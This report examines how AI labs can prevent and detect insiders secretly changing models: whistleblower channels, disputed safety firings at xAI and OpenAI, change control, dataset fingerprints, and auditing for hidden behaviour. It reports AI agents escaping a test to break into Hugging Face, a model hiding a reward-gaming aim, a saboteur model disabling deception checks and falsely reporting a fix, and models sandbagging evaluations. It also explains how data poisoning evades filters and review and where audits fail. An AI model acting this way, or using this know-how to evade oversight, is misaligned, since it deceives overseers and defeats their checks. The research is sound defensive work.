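The European Commission's AI Office runs an encrypted tool that lets people report breaches of the AI Act anonymously. The EU's whistleblower directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. A researcher in San Francisco can use the tool, but protection against dismissal comes from the member states' employment laws, which she would probably struggle to enforce against a Californian employer.

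Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists outside safety evaluators among the people an employee may safely tell. Labs increasingly invite these evaluators in, so employees have to work out what they may say to them.

### Devin Kim and xAI

Devin Kim joined xAI in 2024 and later led the team that built its tools for post-training research, so he was well placed to change Grok quietly if he had wanted to. He says he argued instead, and on 9 June 2026 he sued xAI and its parent, SpaceX, in a California court, claiming that the company had fired him for it.

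*Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*, a Reuters report in The Spokesman-Review, sets out Kim's main claims. He says he repeatedly warned that neglecting safety would lead the company to break the law by fomenting discrimination and even helping to spread weapons of mass destruction. He blames his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, for ignoring Musk's instructions on safety testing. Ba dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before Kim was due to present his safety findings to the company's leaders.

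Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reports further allegations. Kim, who worked on re-evaluating Grok's political bias after its "MechaHitler" episode, alleges that Ba told him "AI will kill us all anyway". He also alleges that Ba tried to avoid a legally required audit in the EU by misrepresenting a coding model's metrics, until Musk stepped in.

xAI and SpaceX did not respond to reporters when Kim filed, so these are one side's claims. The timing of the dismissal is suggestive, but a manager who had lost patience with Kim for ordinary reasons might also have acted before a big presentation. Kim must also rely on older California law, because SB 53 took effect three months after he lost his job. That probably explains why he stresses unlawful acts and not danger alone.

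If Kim is right, the channel failed only at the supervisor, Ba. Musk apparently wanted the testing, and he intervened over the EU audit, so a way to report concerns without going through Ba might have been enough.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The OpenAI case is harder to judge because both sides have spoken at length and still disagree about what happened. On 1 October 2026 the company fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. A Wall Street Journal account, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the background.

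In July, some of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, investigate, and made Korbak its main technical contact. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, to help. Meanwhile, Balesni was campaigning against new model designs that would do more of their reasoning where humans can't read it. He posted a link to Greenblatt's proposal on the issue in a company chat channel that included the chief scientist, and later discussed his own version of the proposal with a board member and a senior executive.

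On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, published a story claiming that OpenAI's newest model used such a design. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later the company fired all three.

OpenAI says that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators. In a 9 October note, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" the three had published, and that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns. The research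 leaders also endorsed the letter's recommendation that companies preserve people's ability to monitor AI models.

The researchers call the reasons a pretext. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Balesni says that OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from his proposal before sharing it. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him the reason only verbally, that it concerned how he communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job". Wang says the company gave her a different reason, that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says that she had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake she reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem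 with the access itself, which makes the reason Wang says she was given rather puzzling.

OpenAI had a real leak to investigate, and it had not approved Signal for work. Disappearing messages also prevent the company from checking what its staff told an outsider. They don't prove a leak, though, and Korbak says people across Silicon Valley treat them as basic security practice. The three researchers were also prominent critics of the company, but OpenAI had tolerated that for some time. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so.

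OpenAI's silence on specifics counts against it somewhat. The company says it generally keeps employment matters private. That is a fair reason not to publish the details, but not a reason to withhold them from the people it fired. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to him. A short letter to each of them, stating the rule, the act and the date, would let them answer the accusation.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They also asked for answers by 13 November about what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. According to their letter, as reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during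 tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

### Do open channels fail?

The ignored warning is better evidence than either set of dismissals because it doesn't depend on why anyone was fired. Two people used the proper channel and were right, but their warning made no difference until agents had broken into another company. Constantin adds that when OpenAI later replayed the incident through its new monitors, they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead.

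That supports only the claim that open objection can fail to change a decision even when the objector is correct. The evidence that labs punish people for objecting is weaker. The Kim and OpenAI cases are consistent with punishment, as is a third, in which OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026 within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. But in all three the reason is disputed or unexplained, and no court has settled it in public. The known cases are also a skewed sample, because when an engineer objects in review and her colleagues fix the problem, it doesn't make the news. People outside the labs therefore can't tell how often the channels work.

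Even the failures of open objection don't make a good case for secret changes. Korbak, Balesni and Wang lost their jobs, but their argument about monitoring is now public and OpenAI says it agrees. Over a thousand employees of AI companies signed an open letter in July calling for slower development, and two months later the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the idea.

Fear could still discourage researchers from objecting openly. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to third parties. If so, OpenAI will hear fewer warnings like the one it ignored, and some of the people who keep quiet will have access to training data. Someone who expects to be fired for speaking up has less reason to object openly instead of changing a model secretly. A lab can't remove that temptation, but it can make it much weaker with little effort. It can let people raise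 concerns without going through their manager, answer objections with reasons, and put the grounds for a dismissal in writing.

A lab can also write down what staff may tell evaluators, as Korbak has asked. Anthropic did something like this in October 2026, when it gave METR's staff access close to that of its own employees. It told its employees to share information with them except in certain categories, including model architectures. Employees who have read that rule know what they may share before they message an evaluator.

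## How do review and change control work, and what must be added for AI models?

Even if a lab answers objections with reasons, some of its staff will still make changes they shouldn't. Some won't accept the reasons, and others never had an objection, like the biologist who poisoned his colleague's cells to get ahead. Labs therefore also need change control, a set of rules for proposing, reviewing, approving, recording and, if necessary, undoing changes. Software companies developed these rules for ordinary code, where they work fairly well, but they work much less well for models that learn their behaviour from data.

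### One code change, from proposal to release

Suppose an engineer finds a bug in the program that passes users' messages to her lab's model: it cuts off very long messages. The lab keeps the program's code in a version control system, which saves every earlier version of the files and records who changed them and when. She fixes the bug in her own copy of the code, called a branch. Then she proposes merging the fix into the main branch, which the lab uses to build the program that users reach.

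The lab has protected the main branch, so nobody can edit it directly. The system accepts a proposed change only after someone other than its author approves it. The reviewer sees the old and new lines side by side and asks the author to cover one more case, so she adds a line. SLSA's *Source*, part of an open specification that builds on Google's internal practice, requires him to approve the proposal again. Without that rule, an author could get approval for a harmless version and add a harmful line before merging it.

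Automated tests then check that the program still works. A separate build service, which the engineer can't log in to, turns the merged code into a finished program and signs a record, called the program's provenance, of the code, settings and components that went into it. The lab sends the new program to 1% of its servers, then to 10%, then to all of them, while staff watch for errors. An audit log records every step, and the lab keeps the previous version in case it needs to restore it.

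| Step | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | Edits that nobody can trace | Edits made from a colleague's account |
| Protected branch | Edits that skip the process | An administrator who switches the protection off |
| Two-person review | One person's bad judgement or bad intent | Two people who agree, or a reviewer who doesn't read |
| Automated tests | Faults that somebody thought to test for | Everything else |
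| Signed build | A program that doesn't match the approved code | Bad code that a reviewer approved |
| Gradual rollout | An obvious fault reaching everyone at once | A fault that few users would notice |
| Audit log | Later disputes about who did what | Any harm done before someone reads it |
| Rollback | Lasting damage to the system | Damage that users have already suffered |

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) arranges many of these steps into levels, so that customers can ask how well a supplier protects its code. Level 1 requires only version control. Level 2 adds a history that nobody can rewrite, Level 3 adds rules that the system enforces on chosen branches, and Level 4 adds review by a second trusted person. SLSA recommends Level 4 to organisations that want strong protection against unilateral changes. It also has a separate *Build* scale for build services, which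 uses signed provenance to guard against tampering after the build and a hardened build service to guard against tampering during it.

Under SLSA, an approval is also valid only in the place where the reviewer gave it, so moving approved text elsewhere requires another review. This rule might have helped xAI in July 2025, when an update brought retired instructions back into Grok, because any earlier approval of those lines would not have covered their return.

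### Separation of duties and emergency access

In May 2025, somebody got around xAI's review process. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, which describes the company's practice as of May 2024, shows how to make that harder. Borg, the system that runs programs on Google's servers, by default starts a program only if its code has been through the required review and build, even when the person asking has the authority to run it. Settings and the policy that defines the check go through the same review as code, so an engineer can't evade the check by loosening the policy alone. At least once a day, another process looks for running programs that no longer comply and notifies their owners.

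Google built this mainly to protect user data, and it allows looser rules for services that have no access to sensitive information. An AI lab should not copy that exemption, because a bad line in a system prompt can mislead millions of people even if the prompt involves no private data.

SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, includes separation of duties, which means dividing a job so that nobody can do serious harm without an accomplice. NIST advises that the staff who manage access rights should not also manage the audit logs. In the ByteDance case, the former colleagues said login records led them to Tian, and someone able to edit those records would have been much harder to find.

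The catalogue also includes two-person review, which NIST calls dual authorization. Both people must have the skill to judge whether the change is correct, and both are accountable for it. NIST suggests rotating the job among staff, because a pair who always approve each other's work can collude more easily.

In an emergency, such as a chatbot praising Hitler at two in the morning, the engineer on duty should be able to fix the problem without waking a reviewer. At Google, an engineer can override the check in an emergency but must write down a reason. The system logs the reason with a snapshot of the code and alerts the central security team and the team that owns the service. The daily check also looks for programs that staff launched this way. Someone could still abuse the emergency route, but they couldn't do it secretly. This safeguard works only while emergencies are rare, because a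 security team that gets forty alerts a night will stop reading them.

### The same steps for a post-training run

In the earlier example, a researcher secretly made a model favour trains by adding 300 conversations to a post-training dataset. Version control still works on her change, because the dataset is a set of files and its history will show her name. The lab can also protect the branch that holds it. Review is harder. If the dataset has 300,000 conversations and the reviewer spends a minute on each, he needs 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. If he reads 1,000 at random, he has a 63% chance of seeing at least one of hers, but it will look like decent travel advice that happens to recommend a train.

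Automatic filters help less than one might expect. Banerjee and Aarne calculate their effect on pre-training data, starting from the experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor. Those documents contained about 287,000 tokens, the fragments of words that models process. If a filter catches 99.9% of malicious text, an attacker has to submit a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens. That is only 0.00029% of a dataset of 100 trillion tokens. The calculation also assumes that the filter never discards good text, but real filters discard a lot of it.

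SLSA requires the system to show reviewers clearly what would result from accepting a change. A side-by-side view of old and new code comes close to this. Reviewers of training data can see the examples but not the behaviour they will produce, which appears only after training, mixed with the effects of everything else in the run.

A signed build also gives less assurance for an AI model than for ordinary software. A colleague who doubts that a program came from the approved code can often rebuild it and compare the two versions. But training the same model twice on the same data generally produces different weights, because small variations in the calculations add up. Banerjee and Aarne note that auditors who can't reproduce a training run may struggle to rule out foul play, and they would like to see research on runs that anyone can repeat exactly.

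Requiring approval for every change would also slow research. A researcher may try a dozen versions of a dataset in a week and discard eleven. If each version needed a colleague's approval, she would either do less research or find someone who approves everything without looking. Google acknowledges that human review before deployment is poorly suited to the iterative development of machine-learning code, and it uses alternative controls there, which it doesn't describe. NIST wants organisations to manage development and test systems separately from live ones, because development and testing need more flexibility. SLSA lets organisations leave experimental branches unprotected. So there is broad agreement that strict control belongs at the point where an experiment becomes part of something other people use.

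### Fingerprints, records and comparisons

People can't read all of a huge dataset, but a lab can make sure it trains on the data they approved. The basic tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. If anyone alters even one character of the file, the fingerprint changes.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes how to do this for a whole dataset. A program computes a hash for each example, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. The lab publishes that final hash in a log that people can add to but not delete from. Before training starts, the training program recomputes the hash and stops if it doesn't match. Because the hashes are combined in pairs, proving that a particular example belongs to a set of 300,000 takes only about 19 hashes.

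If reviewers approve the dataset on Monday and the researcher adds her conversations on Tuesday, the hash check fails and training will not start. If she added them the week before, the hash includes them and the check passes. The hash shows only that the data has not changed since approval, so the lab also needs to know where the data came from.

Banerjee and Aarne therefore want a fuller record. It would include the source address and date of any text from the web. It would also identify the model that wrote any generated text, because a model can pick up a hidden trait from another model's apparently unrelated output when both come from the same base model. Every filter and edit that staff applied would be listed too. Two people would have to authorise any modification, and the data would be kept in storage that nobody can overwrite.

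This makes review of the data possible again, because the reviewer no longer has to read every example. A dataset of 300,000 conversations might consist of forty batches, and a reviewer can ask who made each one, with what model and for what purpose. The researcher could describe her batch as "general travel advice", which is nearly true. But a colleague might ask why the lab needed more travel advice, and if she lied, there would be a record of the lie. Some research tools already support this kind of review. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a system called LIFEDATA that keeps versions of a dataset with information about who labelled it.

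The training run also needs a record. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what it should contain: the data versions and how the run sampled from them, the training code, the software environment, settings such as random seeds, the start and end times, and fingerprints of the logs and the finished model. A system signs the record and ties it to the model's fingerprint, so nobody can attach it to a different model. Many of these items are short text, so ordinary review works on them. When an OpenAI model was trained in a way that encouraged references to goblins, a reviewer would have had a better chance of catching this in the scoring rule than in the thousands of answers the rule shaped, though the company's staff missed it.

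A signed record is only as reliable as the machine that signs it. If the person who tampers with the data also runs the system that writes the record, the signature proves little, so separation of duties matters here as well. According to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), current methods also lack an efficient way to cryptographically bind evidence about training data to the resulting model. Until researchers develop one, outsiders who read such a record have to trust the lab's training system.

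Banerjee and Aarne want the lab to sign each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) and its fingerprint, and the servers to check periodically that the weights they are running match the approved ones. Two or more people would have to authorise a release, and a log would record who they were, what tests they relied on and how they expected the model to behave. Recording the expected behaviour is unusual and useful, because colleagues can compare it with what the model later does.

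The most thorough version would save the model's state at every training step, along with the data for that step. Banerjee and Aarne admit that this would probably create major storage problems. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so saving it at 100,000 steps would need 200,000 terabytes for the weights alone. Computing the fingerprints is also slow for files this large. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reduces the delay by having the graphics chips check the files as they load them.

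System prompts are much easier to review and control. They are short, so a lab can keep every version, require a second person's approval, and have the servers confirm that they are using the approved text. But reviewers may not understand what they are reading. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a malicious prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor planted earlier. The trigger might look like an odd turn of phrase, so reviewers should ask about any wording whose purpose they can't see.

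For training data, the nearest equivalent to seeing the old and new lines side by side is to compare two models. The lab trains one copy with the new batch and one without it, asks both the same few thousand questions, and shows the reviewer the answers that differ most. If some questions are about travel, the trains should show up. NIST asks for something similar when organisations change ordinary systems. Staff analyse the change in a separate test environment before it goes live and look for intentional malice as well as flaws.

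Such a comparison requires an extra training run, so labs would probably do it on a smaller model, which may react differently. It also doesn't show how changes interact, which was apparently the problem with OpenAI's flattering update. The lab should therefore also compare the finished model with the previous release. Neither comparison will reveal a backdoor, because nobody will think to type its trigger.

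### What to build first

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its author calls a rough research note, sorts labs by how well they are protected. Under Plan C, a lab only audits the trained model for hidden behaviour. Plan B adds controls that stop anyone from replacing the weights or the prompt of a widely deployed model. Plan A adds tamper-proof tracking of all the training data. In January 2026 the author suspected that the leading companies were at Plan C, though this was a personal impression and not a survey finding.

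If the impression is right, it is fairly clear that labs should first build a check that stops an attacker from swapping models at launch. Under Plan C, an attacker doesn't need subtle training data, because it is easier to train a disloyal copy separately and put it on the servers in place of the model that passed the audit. Forethought points out that machine-learning research can't help with this, because it is purely a security problem. Software companies have largely solved it, and a launch check like Google's would stop most such swaps.

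Tracking the data is harder, but the Forethought paper predicts that labs will more likely than not have reached Plan A by the time data poisoning could be catastrophic, because AI will have sped up the engineering. However, nobody can reconstruct a reliable record afterwards. If a lab trains a model on untracked data this year and uses it to write next year's training data, a hidden trait could pass from the first model to the next without appearing in any record. Even an incomplete record would therefore be worth starting now.

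Standards are still being developed. Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write voluntary ones with three levels of protection, the lowest of which would defend against disgruntled employees and criminal groups with up to a million dollars to spend. NIST has been adapting its SP 800-53 controls to AI, and its *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) lists a volume for AI developers. The agency planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. On its website, NIST says the guidance will cover training data, model weights and settings.

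### Rules that bind executives

All these controls need people to enforce them, and those people usually work for the chief executive. Banerjee and Aarne think executives need particular scrutiny, and cite Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as evidence of what happens when powerful managers answer to no one.

An executive is entitled to decide how a company's model behaves, but should have to use the same process as everyone else and leave the same record. Google's launch check is a good example, because it applies even to people who have authority to run the program. A chief executive who wants a new line in the system prompt can ask an engineer to propose it with the executive's name attached. The executive's own account doesn't need permission to edit the prompt.

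An executive could still get around these controls in several ways. Administrators, as SLSA defines them, include people who can change the code's history or the security rules, so an executive could pressure one of them. SLSA recommends that removing anything from the history should take an administrator and at least one other trusted person. It also requires an organisation to restart its claim to a control after any lapse, so switching off review for an afternoon leaves a visible gap. That gap is useful only if someone independent sees it, so alerts about changes to access rights, review rules and logs should go to someone the executive can't dismiss, such as a board committee.

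Who reviews a change matters as much as the rule requiring review. An executive who can choose the reviewer may pick someone agreeable, so the system should assign reviewers from a rotating list. Some security measures make this problem worse. To stop insiders from learning how to evade data filters, Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing the work among teams that don't see each other's methods. They acknowledge that this slows the work and concentrates power in the few people who know the whole pipeline.

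No internal rule can stop an executive who is willing to replace everyone who objects, but an outside check might. Banerjee and Aarne propose that developers prove to users which model and system prompt they are using, and which written behaviour rules the lab used to train the model. If users could verify this automatically, an executive who swapped the model would have to deceive them as well as the staff. But he could still order a change to the training data, which such proof wouldn't reveal.

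### When AI writes faster than people can read

Two-person review depends on the second person reading the change. That was already the weak point when people wrote all the code, and AI has put it under much more strain. According to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

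In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied code review at a mid-sized software company whose technical chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time AI was writing about 90% of the changes. Output per developer doubled. Total proposed changes rose to 3.1 times the earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times.

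| Share of proposed changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the total number of proposals had tripled, roughly four times as many as before received no written comment from a human reviewer. Throughout the period, about half of all proposals got human approval with no comment at all. The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, stayed flat. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that the revert rate can miss defects and long-term costs. It is even weaker evidence about sabotage, because colleagues won't undo a change built to go unnoticed.

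The study covers one company, which sold business software and gave its staff unlimited AI tools, so AI labs may differ. But AI research shows signs of the same strain. Bodkin and colleagues examined leading open-source AI projects and found that output had risen while human review comments per line of code had fallen. Changes from automated accounts received far fewer comments per line still. They also quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

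AI reviewers can take over some of the work. They read everything and may well catch more ordinary bugs than a tired colleague would. But they have two weaknesses as the second person in a two-person review. First, if the same model writes and reviews the code, it is likely to make the same mistake twice. Second, whoever controls the AI reviewer's instructions can influence its decision. SLSA lets organisations exempt a "trusted robot" from the two-person rule, but only if no one person can influence its identity or its code. An AI agent that an engineer instructs doesn't qualify. If she tells it what to write and then approves the result, only one person has judged the change, even though the log may show two names.

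Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people still understand what they approve. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work, such as a new dataset or a change to the training method, and ask the responsible team to explain its design, code and process without help from AI. The team wouldn't have to explain why the model behaves as it does, since nobody can do that fully. If the team couldn't explain the work, work on it would stop until they could. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its right to release anything and would have to withdraw the affected releases.

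This is a good way to find code that no human has understood. It is less suited to finding a covert change, because the person who made the change understands it and can leave it out of her explanation. It could still help, since her colleagues would also have to understand the work, and one of them might ask about the travel advice. The proposal relies on sampling, so most changes would never be audited.

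### Which changes need strict control

Banerjee and Aarne admit that many of their measures slow people down, and that companies avoid them for that reason. If a lab demands two signatures for everything, its staff may start to sign without reading. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review and to keep track of the code that people no longer look at. A reasonable division for an AI lab would look like this:

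| Change | Control |
|---|---|
| A researcher's own experiment on a copy of the model | An automatic log, with no approval |
| Shared training code | Two-person review and automated tests |
| Data, reward signals and settings for a model that others will use | A second person reviews origin and purpose, a fingerprint fixes the data before training, and the lab compares behaviour afterwards |
| System prompt, serving settings and safety filters | Two-person review, gradual rollout and a logged emergency route |
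| Tests that decide whether a model goes out | Approval from someone outside the team that trained it |
| Weights that the servers load | Two people authorise them, and the servers check the signature |
| Access rights, review rules and the logs themselves | Two people from different departments, with an alert to someone outside management |

Most of a lab's daily activity falls into the top row, which takes researchers almost no effort because logging is automatic. If an experiment turns out well, the lab can use the log to see exactly what went into it and repeat it properly for a release.

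It is hard to notice when an experiment is no longer private. A researcher may train a model for her own use, and a colleague may then use it to write training examples for a shared system. At that point, the model needs the same review as any other source of data. Since dataset records list which model wrote each batch, the lab can automatically reject batches from models that nobody has reviewed.

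The researcher who cares about flying can therefore try her three hundred conversations on her own copy of the model without asking anyone, but she has to tell a colleague what they are for before they can go into the release.

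## Can a secret change be found afterwards?

Suppose the researcher tells nobody what her three hundred conversations are for, and they go into the release. Six weeks later a customer complains that the assistant keeps sending his staff to the railway station. The lab has a finished model, a vague suspicion and whatever records it kept. It can try several detection methods, but each misses some kinds of change.

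### Fingerprints, logs and the loss curve

The quickest check is to compare fingerprints, which would show whether anyone had altered the model, the prompt or the dataset since the lab approved it. Banerjee and Aarne want the servers' check to run through the hardware, which should make the result harder to fake. But the researcher's conversations were already in the dataset when the lab took its fingerprint, so the fingerprints all match.

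Logs record names and times, but they are most useful to people who already know roughly what they are looking for. According to the former colleagues, ByteDance's login records pointed to a suspect only after someone had noticed altered code.

During training, developers also watch the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Random noise in the weights makes the loss jump, and deleted weights show up as zeros in the file. But the loss is an average over an enormous amount of text, so it rises with broad damage and barely changes when a habit appears in only one topic. Three hundred polite conversations about travel would not visibly move it.

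A secret change may also weaken the lab's own defences, such as the program that filters training data. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that staff plant samples they know to be malicious. If the filter lets them through, somebody may have tampered with it.

### Why reading a sample of the data rarely helps

The obvious next step, reading some of the training data, is a weak method, as the experiment with 250 malicious documents shows. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents to the data and checked whether each model had a backdoor that made it write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

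A hundred malicious documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Success therefore depended on the number of malicious documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The largest dataset held 260 billion tokens. If an ordinary document has about 1,000 tokens, that makes 260 million documents, of which roughly one in a million is malicious. A reviewer who reads 10,000 at random has about a 1% chance of seeing one. A 50% chance would require reading about 720,000, which would take 12,000 hours at a minute each. If 250 malicious documents were still enough in a dataset of 100 trillion tokens, a reviewer who read 10,000 would have a one in 40,000 chance of seeing one.

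Nobody has shown that 250 would be enough at that scale. Souly and colleagues did find the same pattern in fine-tuning, the kind of further training that labs do in post-training. Post-training datasets are far smaller, so a reviewer who samples one is much more likely to see a planted example. But the reviewer may not recognise it if it reads as good advice, as the conversations about trains do.

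### Anthropic's blind audit

The lab could investigate the model instead of reading the data. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, tested how well people can do this. They prepared a model with a hidden aim and gave it to four teams of researchers who did not know the aim.

The model aimed to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during post-training. In effect, it did whatever it believed would score well, whether or not that helped the user, and it concealed this aim when questioned. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model on openly available weights in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Their version adds film recommendations to unrelated answers, writes whole numbers with needless decimals and urges users to vote. Each habit looks like a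 harmless quirk, and an auditor has to work out that they share a cause.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden aim. Access seems to have made the difference. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the aim was found with access to the model's weights and training data, but not by the team limited to the API. That team was in much the same position as an outside customer, who uses the API to send a model messages and receive its replies.

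This is good evidence that a thorough audit can work, but four teams are a small sample, and only one was limited to the API. That team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The auditors also knew it was a test, whereas a lab with one complaint about trains can't be sure there is anything to find.

A human team can't play the same game twice, because after the first round its members know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, therefore gave the game to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent with chat, data analysis and tools for examining the model's internals found the aim in 13% of attempts, and tended to fixate on its first idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The agents may do worse on a new game, because the researchers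 had also used this one to develop them.

Two tools were key to winning: one for examining the model's internals, and one for searching the training data by meaning instead of exact wording. An agent that suspects the model of pleasing its scorers can use the search to find and read passages about scorers.

### Later audits, good and bad

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They prepared three models that sabotaged Anthropic's work and two that did not. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations, and then one researcher had two hours to judge the results. He classified all five models correctly and estimated a probability above 97% that each saboteur was trying to harm the company.

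Some of the evidence was blatant. One model, asked to repair a crashing program that checked AI output for signs of deception, switched off those checks and reported that the program was fixed. These models had not been trained to conceal their sabotage, so the result is little evidence of how well a careful attacker could be detected. Even so, the agent's report exposed only one of the three. The researcher found the others by reading the most suspicious conversations himself.

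Auditors did badly in a harder test run by the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how they were given five models and had to identify the two that were *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing worse in tests than they could. The auditors could examine the models' internal activity but did not know how the models had been trained. After 160 person-hours they had judged only one model correctly, having missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged the three that were not sandbagging. The organisers gave them 80 more hours and let them train the models further. The auditors then judged two of the five correctly, which was still worse than chance.

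Taylor and colleagues also found that training the sandbagging models on a single correct answer to a test question restored all of them to full ability. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it is more useful for repairing a model than for detecting sandbagging. A lab may be able to undo this kind of change without finding out who made it.

Access to the training data is probably part of the reason the Anthropic teams succeeded and the sandbagging auditors, who didn't have it, failed. But the tasks were also different, and in the sandbagging exercise an opposing team was working hard to mislead the auditors, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

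*AuditBench* offers a broader comparison, using 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, hostility to AI regulation or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model repeatedly with different tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58% with the best tool, in which a second AI model wrote many varied prompts. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. The scoring was also generous, because the agent could submit ten guesses and succeed if any was right, whereas a real investigator would have no known answer to check guesses against.

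One of the 14 behaviours closely resembles a well-meant secret change. The model cares strongly about animal welfare and withholds information from users who might harm animals. Using only ordinary conversation, the agent identified this behaviour in 60 of 64 runs. But it found the hostility to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs on one group of models, because that hostility appears only when someone asks about specific legislation. In 2026 tests, auditors with only outside access also missed narrowly targeted hidden loyalties. The bias towards trains is probably harder to find than the animal welfare behaviour but easier than the hostility to regulation, since people often ask an assistant about travel but few testers would think to.

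The agent in *AuditBench* was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger model would probably do better. Users of a live system can also do some of the testing, as Grok's users did when they noticed the May 2025 change within hours.

### What the model's internals can show

When a model processes text, it produces internal numbers called activations, and researchers can look for patterns in them that go with particular topics or intentions. When Sheshadri, Gupta and their colleagues rebuilt Anthropic's audited model, simple external tests failed to reveal its aim, but they found an internal pattern that appeared whenever the model acted on that aim. They did not run a new audit, so it is unclear whether a team that did not already know the aim would have recognised what the pattern meant.

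In *AuditBench* (February 2026), tools for examining internals helped with some models but did worse overall than the best methods that work from outside the model. In April, *Introspection Adapters* (2026) described a small addition to a model's weights that trains it to report what it has learned. On the same 56 models, this method beat every earlier tool of either kind.

An investigator who suspects a particular behaviour can also test for it by retraining a small part of the model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that models with a hidden behaviour learn it again faster than models that never had it. The researchers could tell the two groups apart by adjusting between 3% and 25% of the weights. The method needs a suspected behaviour to start with, so it is better for confirming a suspicion than for discovering a behaviour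 no one suspects.

The most promising way to investigate the customer's complaint is to compare the model with an earlier copy of itself. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues cite work in which an AI agent examined activations before and after fine-tuning and identified the subject of the new training significantly more accurately than investigators who could only question the models. A lab that had kept the earlier copy might learn this way that something in its last round of training concerned travel.

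A planted behaviour may be easier to find than a real one. Training a model only on one behaviour seems to alter a small and recognisable part of it, whereas training for a normal release mixes the same examples with hundreds of thousands of others.

Access to a model's internals may also help auditors when a developer shows them false results. Tian Keyu's former colleagues allege that he did something like this when he presented another model's pictures as his own. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small models and tested whether an auditor could tell when someone passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. Access to the internals was decisive in that test. When they tested large language models for lies, access to one layer's activity gave most of the benefit, and more access did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie.

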